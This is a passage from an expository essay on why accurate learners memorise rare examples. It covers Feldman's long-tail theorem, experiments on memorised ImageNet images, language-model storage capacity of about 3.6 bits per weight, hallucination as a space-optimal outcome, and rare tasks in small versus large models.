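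Feldman proves that a learner's expected error exceeds the best possible by at least τ₁ for every once-seen example it gets wrong, where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In the example it is about 0.00027, so the 342 mistakes from guessing add about 9 percentage points.

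The argument also applies when some labels are wrong. If a tenth of the labels in the example are wrong, a learner that memorises everything it has seen once stores about 68 wrong labels but still gains about 7 points over guessing. When a subpopulation has many examples, however, the learner can infer the correct label from the other examples, and memorising a wrong one can do harm.

How much memorising matters depends on the tail of the distribution of subpopulation frequencies. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the ith most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, failing to fit these examples adds about 7 percentage points to a best possible error of about 15%. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of examples,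 the added error is negligible.

Feldman's measure of memorisation, averaged over training sets, equals the generalisation gap. A learner can therefore narrow the gap by not memorising, but this can also make it less accurate. In the 1,000-example case, guessing on examples seen only once narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to 9 but raises the error from 34% to 43%.

Minimising a standard error bound also leads to the wrong choice here. One common type of bound adds a penalty of at least 1/n for each memorised example, where n is the number of training examples. Guessing already gets half the labels right, so memorising one lowers the training error by only 1/(2n) on average, and a learner that minimised the bound would memorise none of them. Feldman explains that a bound that assumes nothing about the frequencies must hold even when every example seen only once is useless.

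### Storing irrelevant detail

A learner may need to store much more than labels. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, construct tasks in which every learner close to the best possible accuracy must satisfy

$$I(X; M \mid P) \ge c\,nd$$

for some constant c greater than zero. X is the training set of n examples with d bits each, M is the trained model and P is the true distribution of the data. Even someone who already knew P would learn a fixed fraction of the training set's bits from the model, and those bits are irrelevant to the task.

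In one task, each example is a list of binary features, and the learner has to identify the cluster it comes from. Each cluster fixes the values of some features, and the rest are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose there are 1,000 features and a cluster fixes 100. Two examples from that cluster agree on about 550 features: the 100 fixed ones and about half of the other 900. Examples from different clusters agree on about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16.

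A learner with one example of a cluster can recognise more examples by comparing whole lists of features, but it can't tell which 100 features matter. If it stored only half the features, the average lead of 50 matches would fall to 25, while the random variation would fall only from 16 to 11, so it would confuse clusters more often.

The proofs assume that the clusters are independent. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies language and images considerably, but they expect weaker versions of the results to hold without the assumption.

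### Removing memorised images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the long-tail argument on real images. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, giving every network a random 70% of the training images. Measuring memorisation directly, by removing one image at a time and retraining repeatedly, would have taken millions of training runs.

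Each image was therefore in the training data of some networks and not others. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates how strongly the networks memorise its label. The same comparison on a test image estimates how much the training image influences the networks' accuracy on that test image.

About 32% of ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included mislabelled and ambiguous pictures. But the difference is modest, and removing an image also removes any general features the network could have learned from it. When Becker and colleagues penalised memorisation directly, using random-label heads, accuracy fell on CIFAR-100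 but rose on the full ImageNet dataset.

Feldman and Zhang then paired each memorised training image with any test image of the same class on which it raised the networks' accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet, but only 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary less and each class has many examples. Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts.

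Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the drop came from the paired test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. The drop probably overstates the effect on fresh images, because Feldman and Zhang used the same test images to choose which training images to remove. Some pairs are also artefacts of how people collected the photographs. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or pictures taken together, although more than 80% of influences were lower.

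### How much a language model can store

A language model that completes a sentence from its training data may have memorised it or may simply predict English well. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing code lengths. If the trained model gives a passage x probability p(x) and a reference model gives it p_ref(x), the unintended memorisation is

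$$\log_2 \frac{\max\{p(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\ \text{bits}.$$

A passage that takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained one counts as 50 bits of memorisation. A correct sum counts as little memorisation, because a reference model that can do arithmetic also predicts it.

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains exactly 704 bits and no pattern to learn. The total memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These values are lower limits, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

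At 3.65 bits per weight, a model with 6.86 million weights can store about 36,000 of these sequences in full. If the dataset contains ten times as many sequences, the model can store at most about 70 bits of each on average. Memorisation per passage also fell on ordinary web text as the dataset grew. The loss on new text rose at first and began to fall only once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, which is another form of double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

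At the same rate, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about one bit for every 500 tokens, although the rate comes from measurements of far smaller models. A large model therefore has to rely on patterns for most text.

This average is a poor guide to rare facts, which could take up far more than their share of the space. For real text, the method also would not count a rare fact as memorised if both models had memorised it, which could happen because the reference model had trained on a larger dataset that included the smaller model's training data.

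### False facts accepted with confidence

Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that when a model has too little space for every random fact, the most space-efficient solution is to hallucinate rather than only forget some facts or become less certain. They consider a model that assigns each possible claim a confidence between 0 and 1. A small, random set of claims are facts, and all the others count as false.

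The model can store the position, in a sequence of random sets, of one that contains all n facts, instead of storing a list of the facts, as in Manoj and Srebro's proof. A random set containing a fraction q of all possible claims includes all n facts with probability q^n, so the position takes about log₂(1/q) bits per fact. The model can then accept every claim in the set, including all the facts and a fraction q of the false claims.

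According to the theorem, when facts are a tiny share of the possible claims, the minimum number of bits any method needs per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's confidence scores on facts and its scores on false claims. With limits on the average logarithmic loss for facts and for false claims, the solution that needs the fewest bits gives every fact the same high confidence. It also gives exactly that confidence to a fraction q* of false claims, and zero to the rest. The divergence is then log₂(1/q*).

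Suppose a model has 20 bits for each of 10,000 valid identification numbers, out of 10 trillion possible ones. It will confidently accept about one false number in a million, or almost 10 million false numbers. Raising the confidence required for acceptance doesn't help, because these false numbers score as high as the real ones.

A model needs slightly less memory if it can miss some facts. A model that accepts every fact and one false claim in a thousand needs about 10 bits per fact. If it accepts only 90% of the facts and still accepts one false claim in a thousand, it needs about 8.5. If it must reject every false claim, the memory needed per fact grows without limit as the number of possible claims increases.

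Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings and fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion weights on 10,000 identification numbers or real book numbers. As predicted, some false strings scored as high as real ones. The small transformers used about 12% more information than the minimum for their error rates, and the fine-tuned model used 14% to 22% more. The scores were less sharply divided than the theory predicted, especially when training put little emphasis on the facts.

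They also argue that regularisation makes this problem worse. Regularisation limits how much information the weights contain about the training data, which helps to keep out noise. But a telephone number that appears once has no more pattern than a wrong label, so regularisation excludes it too. This is plausible but untested, because their experiments varied the model's size and the emphasis on facts, not the strength of regularisation. The experiments also trained models to separate facts from random falsehoods, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict the next token. Looking facts up in an external source avoids the space limit.

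### Rare tasks in small and large models

Some rare material does follow a short rule, and small models can still fail to learn it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, first studied networks trained on a mixture of simple regression tasks. They prove that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the largest value of

$$\text{frequency of the task} \times \text{strength of the feature in that task}.$$

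Suppose one task supplies 95% of the examples and another supplies 5%, and in both the features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If each feature's score is its strength multiplied by its task's share of the examples, the common task's first four features score 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's strongest feature scores 0.05. A network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task, although it could learn that task well if trained on it alone. A network with room for five features starts to learn the rare task too.

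A small network also forgets rare examples during training, because updates from common tasks overwrite what it learned from one batch of them before the next arrives. A larger network fits the common tasks well enough that their updates become small, so it retains more between batches.

Huang and colleagues tested this on OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights by inserting two artificial tasks into ordinary text. The tasks were modular addition and comparing tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also answered held-out questions correctly, so they had not just memorised the examples. The models learned less well when the same total number of examples came in larger, less frequent groups. In a model with 20 million weights, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction needed for the comparison task,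 but in one with a billion weights the average overlap was close to zero.

Memorisation can therefore help a model find a short rule by retaining rare examples until there are enough to reveal the pattern. The evidence comes from two inserted tasks, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that this effect fully explains the advantages of larger models.

### A rule with the exceptions it needs

A defender of the compression account can accept all these results. If accurate prediction requires exceptions, the shortest adequate description is a rule plus those exceptions, much like the programs that fit noisy labels. On this view, the compression principle still holds, but a good model need not be small.

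The prequential code supports this reply, because the learner that memorises each label at first sight predicts better and has the shorter code. In the example with 1,000 training examples, it needs one bit for each of about 816 subpopulations and none for repeats. A learner that waits for a second example before memorising needs about 948 bits.

The two-part code does not favour the better predictor. At a penalty weight of 1, memorising once-seen labels doesn't improve the learner's score under the code, and neither does storing wrong ones. At any higher weight, memorising once-seen labels worsens the score, even though it would cut the learner's error from 43% to 34%. The heavier penalty that Zhu and Srebro recommend against lucky classifiers would therefore remove useful exceptions as well. To decide which exceptions are needed, the learner needs some information about how common rare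 subpopulations are, which description length alone doesn't provide.

The cluster task is a harder case for the defender. Someone who knew the clusters could identify each one by 20 of its fixed features. Each feature takes about 10 bits to name and one bit for its value, so this description takes about 220 bits per cluster instead of 1,000. Brown and colleagues show that short, accurate models of this kind exist for some of their tasks, but that no learner can find them from the available examples.

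A learner that looked for the shortest way to tell its training examples apart might also choose 20 features. With one example per cluster, only about two of those would be fixed. A new example from the cluster would then match on about 11 of the 20, compared with 10 for an unrelated example, and that difference is almost useless for prediction. The learner would predict much better if it kept the whole 1,000-bit example. More examples from each cluster would gradually reduce how much it has to store, by showing which features are fixed.

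The defender could propose averaging over all the short descriptions that fit, as a Bayesian would. That would predict well, but the average depends on every feature of the stored example, so the learner would still need to keep all 1,000 bits.
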